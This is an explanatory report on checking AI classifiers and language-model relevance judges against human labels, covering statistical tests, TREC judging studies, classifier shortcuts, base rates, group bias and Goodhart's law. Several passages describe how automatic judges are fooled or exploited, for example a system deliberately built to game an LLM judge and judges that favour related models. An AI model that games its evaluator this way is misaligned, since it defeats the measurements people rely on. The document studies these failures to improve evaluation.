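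In this example, the worker is ahead by 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of 10. But with only 100 posts, a true gap of 10 points or more could easily appear as a gap of 2 by chance. A one-sided t-test gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the model does not beat this worker. With 200 posts and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.014, and the model would pass if the other two comparisons came out the same way. It would also have passed with 100 posts if the annotators had been experts, because the margin would have been 20 points.

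The test is more lenient when the human annotators are experts. Calderon and colleagues argue that experts cost more and are harder to match, so researchers should accept a somewhat larger loss in exchange for the savings. A margin of 0.2 is still generous, since a model could pass even if experts matched their colleagues better than it did on many items. Researchers can choose a smaller margin if mistakes would have serious consequences.

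Unlike a correlation, the test gives a clear result, and it uses individual labels instead of a majority vote. It can be adapted for ranking by converting each annotator's and the model's ratings into ranks and comparing the ranks. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

One of their datasets shows that the test has a serious problem with rare qualities. Experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. A small Mistral model did at least as well as the average expert on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models, mainly because it also gave nearly everything a 5. A model that always gives the most common rating scores well on the test because it ties with the experts on most items.

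Jia and colleagues' test set contains 200 posts and only two rare cases, so a model that always output 1 could do worse than a left-out annotator on about two posts. It would pass the test comfortably without detecting either rare case. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, which helps only if the sample contains enough of them.

### Results with models from 2026

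The original test also needs the same people to label all the items, but crowd workers usually label only a few posts each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure draws a random sample of items (the same item can appear more than once), picks three human labels for each, and calculates alpha for the three. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. This is repeated a few hundred times, and the model passes if alpha rises, or falls by less than a set margin, in at least 95% of the repetitions.

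The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 − alpha. Alpha could fall by at most 0.038 for raters with an alpha of 0.62, like the crowd workers that Wang and colleagues hired, and by only 0.01 for raters with an alpha of 0.90. Omar and colleagues could check the test against the truth on one dataset, whose images already had verified labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

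They then tested 18 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that had the model reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on eight and nine of 17. These rates are not comparable with the nine out of ten in the 2025 study, which counted a dataset as a success if any model passed.

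The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. On a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, replacing a person's label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed alpha only from 0.72 to 0.73. On a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly, alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.57. No model passed on a well-known hate speech dataset either. A developer who wants to downrank hostile posts therefore can't rely on a model's success with a related construct such as abuse.

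When human agreement is close to zero, even a model that answers at random can pass the test, because it cannot make agreement much worse. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. The test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters. It can also miss a model's poor agreement with a smaller group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed, all because they did not pass among Latinx raters.

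The procedure also replaces only one of the three labels on each panel, and the agreement between the two remaining people raises alpha. In a ranking system, the model replaces all the annotators. Passing the test is good evidence that the model is about as useful as one more rater from the same pool, but, like Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' comparison, it doesn't establish that the model can replace the whole panel.

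### How many labels does a rare quality need?

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough. In simulations where the model was better than the human annotators, it passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. They add that tasks with only two labels need more items. A rare quality needs even more, because few items in a random sample test whether the classifier can find it. If 1% of posts are hostile, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

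The margin of error for recall depends on the number of hostile posts in the sample. If a classifier's true recall is 0.7, estimating it to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 80 hostile posts, by the usual formula for a proportion. Finding that many means labelling about 800 posts if 10% are hostile, or about 8,000 if 1% are. With three raters per post, the 1% case requires about 24,000 labels. A test set with two hostile posts is almost useless for estimating recall, because even if the classifier found both, its true recall could be as low as 16%.

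Developers can avoid most of this work by using the classifier to choose which posts people label. Suppose it flags 1,200 of 100,000 posts. People label 300 of the flagged posts and call 240 of them hostile, which gives a precision of 0.8 and implies that about 960 of the flagged posts are hostile. They also label 1,000 of the 98,800 unflagged posts and find four hostile ones, which implies that the classifier missed about 395. Estimated recall is 960 / (960 + 395), or 0.71, and the estimate requires 1,300 labelled posts instead of 8,000.

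Labeling fewer posts makes the estimate of recall less certain, since it depends heavily on those four posts. Four could easily have turned up by chance if the true rate were a quarter of the observed rate or more than twice it, so the real recall might be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The estimate of precision is much more certain because it uses all 300 flagged posts. A developer who mainly worries about burying harmless posts can therefore get a useful answer with little labeling. One who worries about missing hostile posts has to label many more of the posts the classifier didn't flag, perhaps concentrating on those that scored just below the threshold.

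The developers must also account for how they chose the posts. If they simply pooled all 1,300, they would count 244 hostile posts, 240 of them flagged by the classifier, and would report a recall of 98% instead of 71%.

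## Can language models replace the human raters who judge search results?

The tests described so far compare a classifier's labels with people's labels one item at a time, but search engineers usually want to know whether one version of their ranking is better than another. The number of pages a rater misjudges may not show whether the rater's judgments identify the better version. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether language models can replace people as raters.

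### From grades to an order of systems

The standard academic procedure for judging search results comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the process. Each team runs its search system on the same topics, and NIST pools the top results from all the systems. The person who invented a topic then judges which pooled documents are relevant to it. The judging takes about six contractors two to four weeks for a typical set of topics.

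Many raters grade passages, for example from 0 for one that has nothing to do with the query to 3 for one that is devoted to answering it. A common formula for turning the grades of a system's results into a score, nDCG, divides each grade by log₂(1 + rank), so the first result counts in full, the third counts half and the seventh a third. It then adds these up and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible ordering. Each system's average score over all topics determines its place among the systems.

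Kendall's tau measures how well two such orders match by going through every pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Like Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau runs from −1 to 1. A tau of 0.9 means that the two rankings put 5% of pairs in opposite order.

Suppose three systems each return ten pages, all different, and people and two models label the 30 pages as relevant or not. The table shows how many of each system's pages the people and each model labeled relevant.

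| | People | Erratic model | Biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| System B | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| System C | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| **Labels that match people's** | | 17 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| **Kendall's tau** | | 1 | −1 |

The erratic model mislabels four of A's pages, five of B's and four of C's. Its labels are barely better than chance, but its errors affect all three systems and partly cancel, so their order doesn't change. The biased model mislabels only six pages, but it rejects three relevant pages from A and accepts three irrelevant pages from C, which is enough to reverse the order. This could happen if A finds pages that answer the query in different words, C finds pages that repeat the query, and the model wrongly treats that repetition as a sign of relevance.

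### The case for replacement

Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models, together with expert raters, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) compared raters' judgments with the preferences of the people who had made the searches. These searchers marked results as good, neutral or bad, which gave about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. GPT-4 predicted the preferences 28% more accurately than typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers. Agreement with searchers is better evidence than agreement with hired raters, who can misunderstand what a searcher wanted. However, outsiders can't repeat the test because the data and the version of GPT-4 were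 private.

Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 query-document pairs from public TREC data. Kappa between GPT-4 and the TREC assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. Asking the model to rate topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to imitate five raters lowered it by 0.13. They then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with differences that a reader could not have predicted from the wording.

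For comparison, two groups of trained people reached a kappa of 0.52 on similar material. Rankings of 110 systems based on the model's labels had a tau of between 0.77 and 0.86 with rankings based on the assessors' labels, depending on the scoring formula. In an older study by Ellen Voorhees, rankings based on different people's labels had a tau of 0.94. The model therefore seems to agree with assessors about as well as a second person does on single documents, but to change the ranking of systems more. This would be expected if people's errors are more random than the model's, though the evidence is only suggestive because the collections differ.

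*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced free software that reproduces Bing's method. The same group tested it during TREC 2024 in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of rankings, and NIST's assessors judged 27 topics without a model's help. UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, judged the same topics, and the resulting order of the systems had a tau of 0.89 with the assessors' order. When the systems were ranked on one topic at a time, tau averaged only 0.55. Averaging over topics cancelled many of the errors, as it did for the erratic model above, and with only nine topics the overall tau fell to 0.77. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's labels could replace manual ones for comparing systems.

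Companies have since gone further than these two studies. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures the relevance of its search results. Pinterest trained a small open model on 800,000 human labels. On new results, the model gave the same grade as people 82.9% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.51. The cost of a label fell from ten cents to 0.002 cents. With many more labels and a better way of sampling queries, Pinterest's experiments can now detect changes in relevance as small as 0.25%, compared with 1.3% to 1.5% before.

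The model slightly overrates Pinterest's results, but it does so for the old and new versions of the ranking alike. Experiments measure the difference between versions, and in the US the model's average error in that difference was 0.000, on a score that can't exceed 1. For searches in Germany, it was −0.004, which may be partly noise. But a 0.25% change in such a score is at most 0.0025, so if German experiments became as sensitive as American ones, an error of this size could be mistaken for a real effect.

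Other results from 2026 show the same gap between agreement on single documents and agreement on how systems rank. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance judgements, and the best agreed with the human judgements at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a tau of 0.90 to 0.93 between the system rankings that human and automatic labels produced on two collections. On one collection, which had 16 systems and thus 120 pairs of systems, only about four pairs changed order under the better of the two scoring formulas.

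### The best systems, and systems that use the judge

A high tau can hide disagreement about the top systems, which a researcher must rank correctly to show that a new system is the best so far. Clarke and Dietz reanalysed the TREC 2024 results in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) and pointed out that very weak systems raise tau because any judge can tell them from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, which means that people and UMBRELA ranked about a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite order.

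The drop in tau to 0.51 doesn't show that UMBRELA is worse than a second human assessor. The best systems have similar scores, and with 27 topics, two people might also have ranked many of them differently. Upadhyay and colleagues couldn't check this because they lacked the time and money to have people judge the same topics twice. But nobody had shown that UMBRELA was good enough to choose among the best systems.

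The more serious objection is that the evaluation would be circular. Soboroff argues that judging relevance and searching are the same problem, since both involve predicting which documents are relevant. If developers had a model that judged relevance very well, they would put it in the search engine, and they would then be checking the model's results against its own labels.

Suppose that half of the candidate pages are relevant and that a model mislabels one page in five at random. The model would give a score of 80% to a system whose results are all relevant, and 62% to one with 70% relevant results. Both scores are too low, but they rank the two systems correctly. A third system that used the model to pick its results would score 100%, higher than the system whose results are all relevant, even though only 80% of its own results would be relevant.

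Clarke and Dietz found much the same with real systems. They reordered the results of every TREC submission by UMBRELA's labels and then used the same labels to score them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human labels. Among the top five systems, seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order on the human labels (tau = −0.40). The reordering did improve the systems by human standards, so developers are likely to do it.

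This simulation is an extreme case, because the ranker and the judge shared every error. Clarke and Dietz also entered a system in TREC that they had designed to exploit an automatic judge. It used GPT-4o with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and it ranked fifth on UMBRELA's labels but 28th on the human assessors' labels. Even without such deliberate design, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that language models used as judges had "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers". In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), judges built from ranking models favoured the model they came from most, followed by closely related models.

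A social media platform would make the same mistake if it used a classifier to downrank hostile posts and then used the same classifier to measure how hostile the feed still was. The measured hostility would fall even if the platform had downranked the wrong posts.

Soboroff adds that a fixed set of labels puts a ceiling on what an evaluation can detect. If a new system finds relevant documents that the judge had rejected, those documents count as mistakes, so a system that is better than the judge can't get a perfect score. He accepts that human labels impose a ceiling too, but thinks it is a more sensible one because search engines are trying to match human judgement. The 80% and 62% scores above show that a judge can still rank systems correctly below the ceiling. The ceiling becomes a serious problem when an older model judges a newer one, or when only some of the systems share the judge's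 errors.

Surface features can produce errors of this kind. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that models sometimes rated irrelevant passages as relevant because they contained query words, and that some prompts made this less likely. A model with this flaw would favour search systems that match words over those that match meaning. Document authors could also exploit the flaw, which a later section covers.

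### Replies and mixed judging

Thomas and colleagues, who defend automatic judging, acknowledge that a search engine could adapt to a model's quirks instead of becoming more relevant, but they write that their data showed no sign of this yet. At Bing, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent labels every week. Disagreement rarely shifted much, and when it did, the model was right about as often as the assessors. Bing also retrained parts of its ranker on the model's labels, which produced about six months' worth of normal improvement in one step. The model could then no longer serve as an independent test of those parts, but Bing could still check them against searchers' own preferences, which most users of automatic judges can't do.

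Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that knows more about relevance than the systems it tests, for instance because its developers trained it on human judgements of the same topics. Pinterest's judge has learned from many human labels, but that may not give it enough of an advantage over the ranker it tests. According to *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2024), Pinterest trained its search ranker on up to 30 million labels from a language model that had itself learned from human labels. The judge described in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) has a very similar design to that model. To avoid bias, Wang and colleagues continued to use human labels for experiments that changed the relevance ranking model, which seems right and concedes the critics' main point.

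People and models can also share the work. At TREC 2024, the organisers tested two ways of doing this on separate sets of about 30 topics. In one, UMBRELA discarded the passages it considered irrelevant, about 40% of the total, and people judged the rest. In the other, people saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Upadhyay and colleagues found that neither method ranked the systems more like fully manual judging did than UMBRELA's labels alone, and concluded that the human effort had no obvious benefit.

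That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The two mixed methods and the fully manual one covered different topics, and a system's rank depends partly on the topics, so even perfect labels would not have produced a perfect match. In the mixed methods, people also can't recover a relevant passage that the model has already discarded, and people who see the model's grade may be reluctant to change it. The average per-topic tau with UMBRELA was 0.72 when assessors saw its grades and 0.55 when they worked alone, though the difference in topics could explain part of the gap.

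A more recent proposal, *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026), recommends that people first judge a smaller number of well-chosen documents instead of covering every topic evenly. The method turns their judgements into a short description of what counts as relevant to a topic, and a model then uses the description to judge the remaining documents. This gives the model some of the extra knowledge that Soboroff asks for.

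Human labels are most valuable for comparing good rankers that perform about equally well, especially if one of them uses the same kind of model as the judge. These labels need not be very expensive. A score like Pinterest's adds up a contribution from each of the top 25 positions, so a page in the same position in both rankings adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't need a label for the comparison. If two rankings agree on 20 of the 25 positions, people have to label at most ten pages per query instead of 30. At ten cents a label, a comparison on 1,000 queries would cost no more than $1,000.

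## Why can a classifier pass its test and still misjudge the posts in a feed?

Agreement on a held-out set measures how well a classifier reproduced people's labels on one collection of posts at one time. It can still fail in a feed because it learned a shortcut that happened to work on that collection, because the feed contains different posts, because its errors mostly affect one group of people, or because the language or the model has changed since the test.

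### Length instead of nuance

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of changing people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Two of them used classifiers from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity and other qualities. One classifier scored nuance, which Jigsaw defined as including several points of view to give a full picture, or adding useful detail or context.

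On test data, the nuance classifier had an AUC of 0.88. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen comment with the quality scores higher than a randomly chosen comment without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The researchers dropped the classifier anyway because it mostly picked up comment length, and they blamed poor training data for this. (Their main text still lists nuance among the qualities they upranked, but their table of weights leaves it out.) They kept the reasoning and curiosity classifiers, both with an AUC of 0.87, so nobody could have identified the faulty classifier from its test result.

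Presenting two sides of an argument takes words, so nuanced comments tend to be long. Suppose that 88% of nuanced comments are long, compared with 12% of the others. A program that only separated long comments from short ones would then have an AUC of 0.88, counting ties as half. It would do equally well on held-out comments, because they come from the same collection. But in a feed, it would rank a long rant above a short post that concedes a point to the other side.

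The quickest check is to correlate the classifier's scores with comment length. A correlation doesn't prove that the classifier relies on length, since nuanced comments really are longer, so it helps to compare comments of similar length. Within such a group, the AUC of a program that scores only by length would fall to 0.5, while a classifier that recognised nuance would keep much of its advantage.

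Developers can also edit comments to make pairs that differ in only one respect. Adding three repetitive sentences to a one-sided comment shouldn't raise its nuance score, and halving a two-sided comment while keeping both sides shouldn't lower its score much. People have to confirm that each edit didn't change the nuance.

These two checks work only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Reading the top-ranked posts can reveal others. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) read the harmless tweets that hate speech classifiers had scored highest. Some mentioned other people's hate speech, for example to ask who had said it. Others would have been hateful with a few letters changed, such as one that called emigration a catastrophe. The classifiers were apparently reacting to words that often occur in hateful posts, and edited pairs could test this.

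Stray and colleagues also dropped classifiers for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation, because they flagged too many constructive comments. A profanity classifier can correctly detect swear words and still be useless for finding unconstructive comments, since people also swear when they console a friend.

Testing classifiers one at a time can also hide overlap in what they detect. The classifiers for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation each had an AUC above 0.9, but their scores were so strongly correlated that the researchers averaged them and gave the average a single weight. If all three mainly detected anger, separate weights would have penalised anger three times.

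### Different posts in the feed

Jigsaw trained the classifiers in the challenge on 11,973 comments from Reddit, Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other forums. The researchers then also used them on Facebook and X, and on posts as well as comments. Another of the five algorithms had to find posts about politics or social issues, and its classifier reached an F1 of 0.73 on held-out posts from X. It also ran on Facebook and Reddit, where people write differently, and the test on X doesn't measure how well it worked there.

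Some posts never reach the classifier. Stray and colleagues left images and videos without text where the platform had put them, so an insulting picture with no caption could stay at the top of a feed that downranked insults. When a picture had a written description, the classifiers scored the description, which on Facebook was often written by another AI model. Classifiers can also miss part of a long post. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult in the last line of a long post had no effect on the score, and a test set of short comments would not reveal this.

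Sarcasm is hard to classify because its meaning often depends on things outside the post. One algorithm in the challenge replaced political posts with others from a prepared stock, and its designers excluded posts from X and Facebook that GPT-4o classified as sarcastic. They could do this because they were choosing which posts to add, whereas a system that reorders a user's existing feed has to score the sarcastic posts too.

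News can make a post less suitable even if the classifier's score is still right. Two days after the US election of November 2024, the designers of another algorithm stopped adding posts from before the result because they would have seemed out of date, even if voters of both parties would have found them interesting in October.

The test may also cover too narrow a range of topics. Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4 on political posts and used it to rank a prepared feed of political posts, so their test suited their experiment. But their correlation of 0.75 doesn't show how well GPT-4 would rate the recipes and football results in a live feed. A mismatch between what the classifier measures and what researchers want to measure can be worse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective API's scores with human labels for political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress,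 and found that no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

### When hostile posts are rarer than in the test

A classifier's precision can fall sharply even if it still distinguishes hostile posts from harmless ones equally well. Suppose it flags 80% of hostile posts (its recall) and 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The table shows the results for 10,000 posts when the base rate of hostile posts drops from 20% in the test set to 2% in the feed.

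| | Test set: 20% hostile | Feed: 2% hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile posts | 2,000 | 200 |
| Harmless posts | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 400 | 490 |
| **Precision** | **0.80** | **0.25** |

The share of flagged posts that are hostile falls from 80% in the test set to 25% in the feed. To get this precision back to 80% without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

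A test sample can contain a much higher share of abusive posts than the feed does. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter collected labels for its classifier of "marginal abuse", meaning abusive posts that don't break the platform's rules. For one sample, Twitter picked posts that an existing model had scored highly or that users seemed likely to report, and annotators called 30% of them abusive. For another, it picked posts at random, weighted by how often people had viewed them, and annotators called only 2% abusive. The first sample is an efficient way to find abuse for training, but a classifier's precision on it would be far higher than its precision in the feed. The second is much closer to what people see.

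Tonneau and colleagues measured the effect on hate speech classifiers. They randomly sampled 240,000 of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The mean score was 87% on short texts written to test known difficulties, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9% on the random tweets.

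Average precision depends on how common hateful tweets are, so the drop from 40% to 9% doesn't mean that the classifiers were four times worse at recognising hate. Random scores would have an average precision equal to the base rate, and 9% is still more than ten times better than that. But a moderator reviewing the flagged tweets would still have to read many that weren't hateful. The task was also harder because offensive tweets that weren't hateful, such as ordinary insults, were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest in each sample of 20,000.

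A feed that uses scores in a weighted sum has a related problem with calibration. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted Perspective API's scores to a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of the posts in a feed are toxic and the classifier separates them equally well, the odds for the same score are 4 × 2/98, or a chance of about 8%. Developers who read 0.8 as 80% would set the penalty much too high. They can correct this by labelling a random sample of posts from the feed and estimating how often posts with each score are toxic.

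### Errors that fall on particular groups

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group. If a group writes 5% of the harmless posts, a classifier could wrongly flag 24% of the group's harmless posts and 4% of everyone else's, and its overall false-positive rate would be 5%.

Yee and colleagues looked for this kind of unevenness in Twitter's marginal-abuse classifier, which scored every public English tweet. If a tweet scored above a threshold, Twitter stopped recommending it to people who didn't follow the author. The classifier also helped rank replies. It didn't remove anything, so a wrongly flagged author would lose readers even though their tweets stayed up.

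The researchers didn't know which groups the people who wrote the tweets belonged to, so they analyzed the words in the tweets instead. They compared the classifier's decisions with labels from five annotators per tweet, then trained a simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether the classifier had wrongly flagged it. They examined the 350 words, out of a vocabulary of 6,313, that most strongly predicted a false positive. Many were names for groups, such as "gay", "muslim" and "lesbian". Others were slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, or words such as "racist" that people may use to object to abuse.

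The list also included "democrat", "republican" and the names of politicians, so using this classifier to downrank posts would have pushed down some ordinary political talk along with the abuse.

The researchers used AUC to measure how serious the problem was for each word. The invented scores below show why the way they used it matters for ranking.

| | Posts with "gay" | Posts without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
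| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Abusive | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Abusive posts score higher than harmless ones both among posts with the word and among posts without it, so the AUC is 1 in each group. But a harmless post with the word scores higher than an abusive post without it. If the feed gives the classifier a weight of −0.3, the harmless post loses 0.15 and the abusive one only 0.12. Yee and colleagues therefore also calculated AUC between abusive posts without a given word and harmless posts that contained it. Retraining the classifier with more labelled tweets, most of them harmless, improved the fairness measures without much loss of overall performance.

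Their method can't find errors that the classifier shares with the annotators, because it counts the annotators' labels as correct. This limitation matters for posts in African-American English, which Jigsaw's Perspective API and academic classifiers disproportionately flag, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Earlier research reviewed by Yee and colleagues suggests that biased annotators are part of the reason. Finding such errors requires new labels from people who know the dialect. To explain the errors, researchers need to know who the original annotators were and what instructions they received, but Jigsaw did not publish enough about either for outsiders to trace the cause.

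The classifier makes the opposite error for other groups and misses abuse aimed at them. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Prompting a language model instead of training a classifier doesn't guarantee equal performance across countries. Tonneau and colleagues prompted two small multipurpose models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, to detect hate speech. Llama's average precision was 13.4% on tweets from India but 1.5% on tweets from Kenya. Most of that gap arises because hate speech was rarer in Kenya, at 0.2% of tweets compared with 1.7% in India, and Llama did roughly eight times better than chance in both countries. Still, a post it flagged in Kenya would be much more likely to be harmless than one it flagged in India.

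The base rate can't explain Llama 3.1's average precision of 2.6% in Nigeria, because the best openly available trained model reached 30.9% on the same tweets. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and larger language models from 2026 may do much better, but a developer can't infer that from their results on American English. Random samples also provide little evidence about small groups. At a base rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 20,000 tweets contains only about 40 hateful ones.

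### When the language or the model changes

People invent new slurs and coded insults, partly to get past classifiers, so a classifier that nobody updates gradually misses more abuse. If it is updated, its new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without version numbers or a full record of changes. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of the service to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text used to test language models. Hartmann and colleagues report that the labels of about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of texts labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

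A platform that removed posts above a fixed threshold could have seen its removals fall by a similar amount overnight. If it had introduced a new ranking in the same week, it might have credited the ranking with making the feed less toxic. Unlike a before-and-after comparison of the feed, an experiment with a control group avoids this mistake, as long as the same version of the classifier scores both groups' feeds.

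A provider can also withdraw its model. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun those measurements or score new posts with the same models. To preserve a baseline, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

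None of the replacements considered is equivalent to Perspective API. Detoxify, an open model trained on Jigsaw's data, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18. OpenAI offers a moderation service under a name that always points to the latest model, so the model may change without the user doing anything. Open safety models such as Llama Guard let developers put their own definition of abuse in the prompt, but every change to the prompt produces a different classifier. A developer could choose the replacement that best matches the archived scores, but this would favour a model that repeats Perspective API's mistakes. Only new human labels can show whether a disagreement with the archived scores is an improvement.

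### What revalidation involves

A validation result applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested, so developers need to record the model, prompt, codebook and threshold used for each result. They then need a fixed set of posts to score again at regular intervals and a fresh random sample from the feed, weighted by views as Twitter's was, for people to label each time. Having people relabel some of the fixed posts as well helps developers find the cause of a change in the results.

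| What has changed | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier's scores on the fixed posts | A new model or prompt |
| People's labels on the fixed posts | Different raters, or a different idea of what counts as hostile |
| Only the agreement on fresh posts | New language, topics or users in the feed |

Small changes in the scores may only reflect the model's randomness. Developers need separate results for each language, platform and group that the ranking affects, and they need extra labels where a random sample contains too few hostile posts.

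A change of model, a new language, a major news event or a jump in the share of flagged posts is a good reason to check the classifier early. The jump may be genuine. If flagged posts double in the week of an election while scores on a fixed set of posts stay the same, the model probably hasn't changed and the increase comes from the feed. People still have to label some of the newly flagged posts to find out whether they are hostile or merely political.

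Comparing an old classifier with its replacement takes fewer labels because, as with two search rankings, people only have to label the differences. Suppose both classifiers score 10,000 recent posts and make different decisions about 300. People label those 300 and side with the new classifier on 180 and the old one on 120, so the new classifier is correct on 60 more posts. Before switching, the developers should check which posts account for the difference, since the 120 new mistakes could all be in one dialect. They also need to label a random sample of the other 9,700 posts, which may include hostile posts that both classifiers missed.

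## What happens when ranking selects for a high classifier score?

Developers usually test a classifier on ordinary posts, but a ranking shows people the posts with the most extreme scores. Agreement with human labels tends to be worse among those posts, even if the classifier works as it did in the test. This is one form of Goodhart's law, best known in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

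*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The table gives invented examples for a feed that upranks thoughtful posts.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise (regressional) | The highest scores are partly lucky errors | A post reaches the top because the classifier happened to overrate it |
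| Extreme values (extremal) | The score tracks quality among ordinary posts but not among extreme ones | Longer posts are usually more thoughtful, but the longest are rants |
| Mistaken causation (causal) | The platform changes something that accompanies quality without producing it | Thoughtful posts attract long replies, so the app nags people to write longer replies |
| Adaptation by others (adversarial) | People who want reach adjust to the score | Authors add "on the other hand" to one-sided posts |

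### What noise costs

No imperfect score avoids noise, but its cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that quality q and score s both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Quality is then

q = ρs + e

where e is the part of quality that the score doesn't predict. It averages zero at every score, so the average quality of the selected posts is ρ times their average score. If a feed selects the top fraction α of posts, and c is the lowest score that gets in, the average selected score is φ(c) / α, where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c. For the top 1%, c is 2.33 and φ(c) is 0.0267, so the average score is 2.67. With a correlation of 0.75, average quality is 0.75 × 2.67 = 2.0.

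| Posts selected | Average score | Average quality | Correlation among the selected posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.53 | 0.28 |

Stricter selection still raises quality, although the selected posts are not as good as their scores. If the platform could select by quality itself, the top 1% would average 2.67. Selecting by classifier score achieves three quarters of the possible gain, however strict the selection.

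The correlation falls because the selected posts have similar scores but still differ a lot in quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normal noise the correlation eventually reaches zero, though extremely slowly. A developer who measures agreement only among top posts should expect much lower agreement than on the held-out set, even if nothing is wrong with the classifier.

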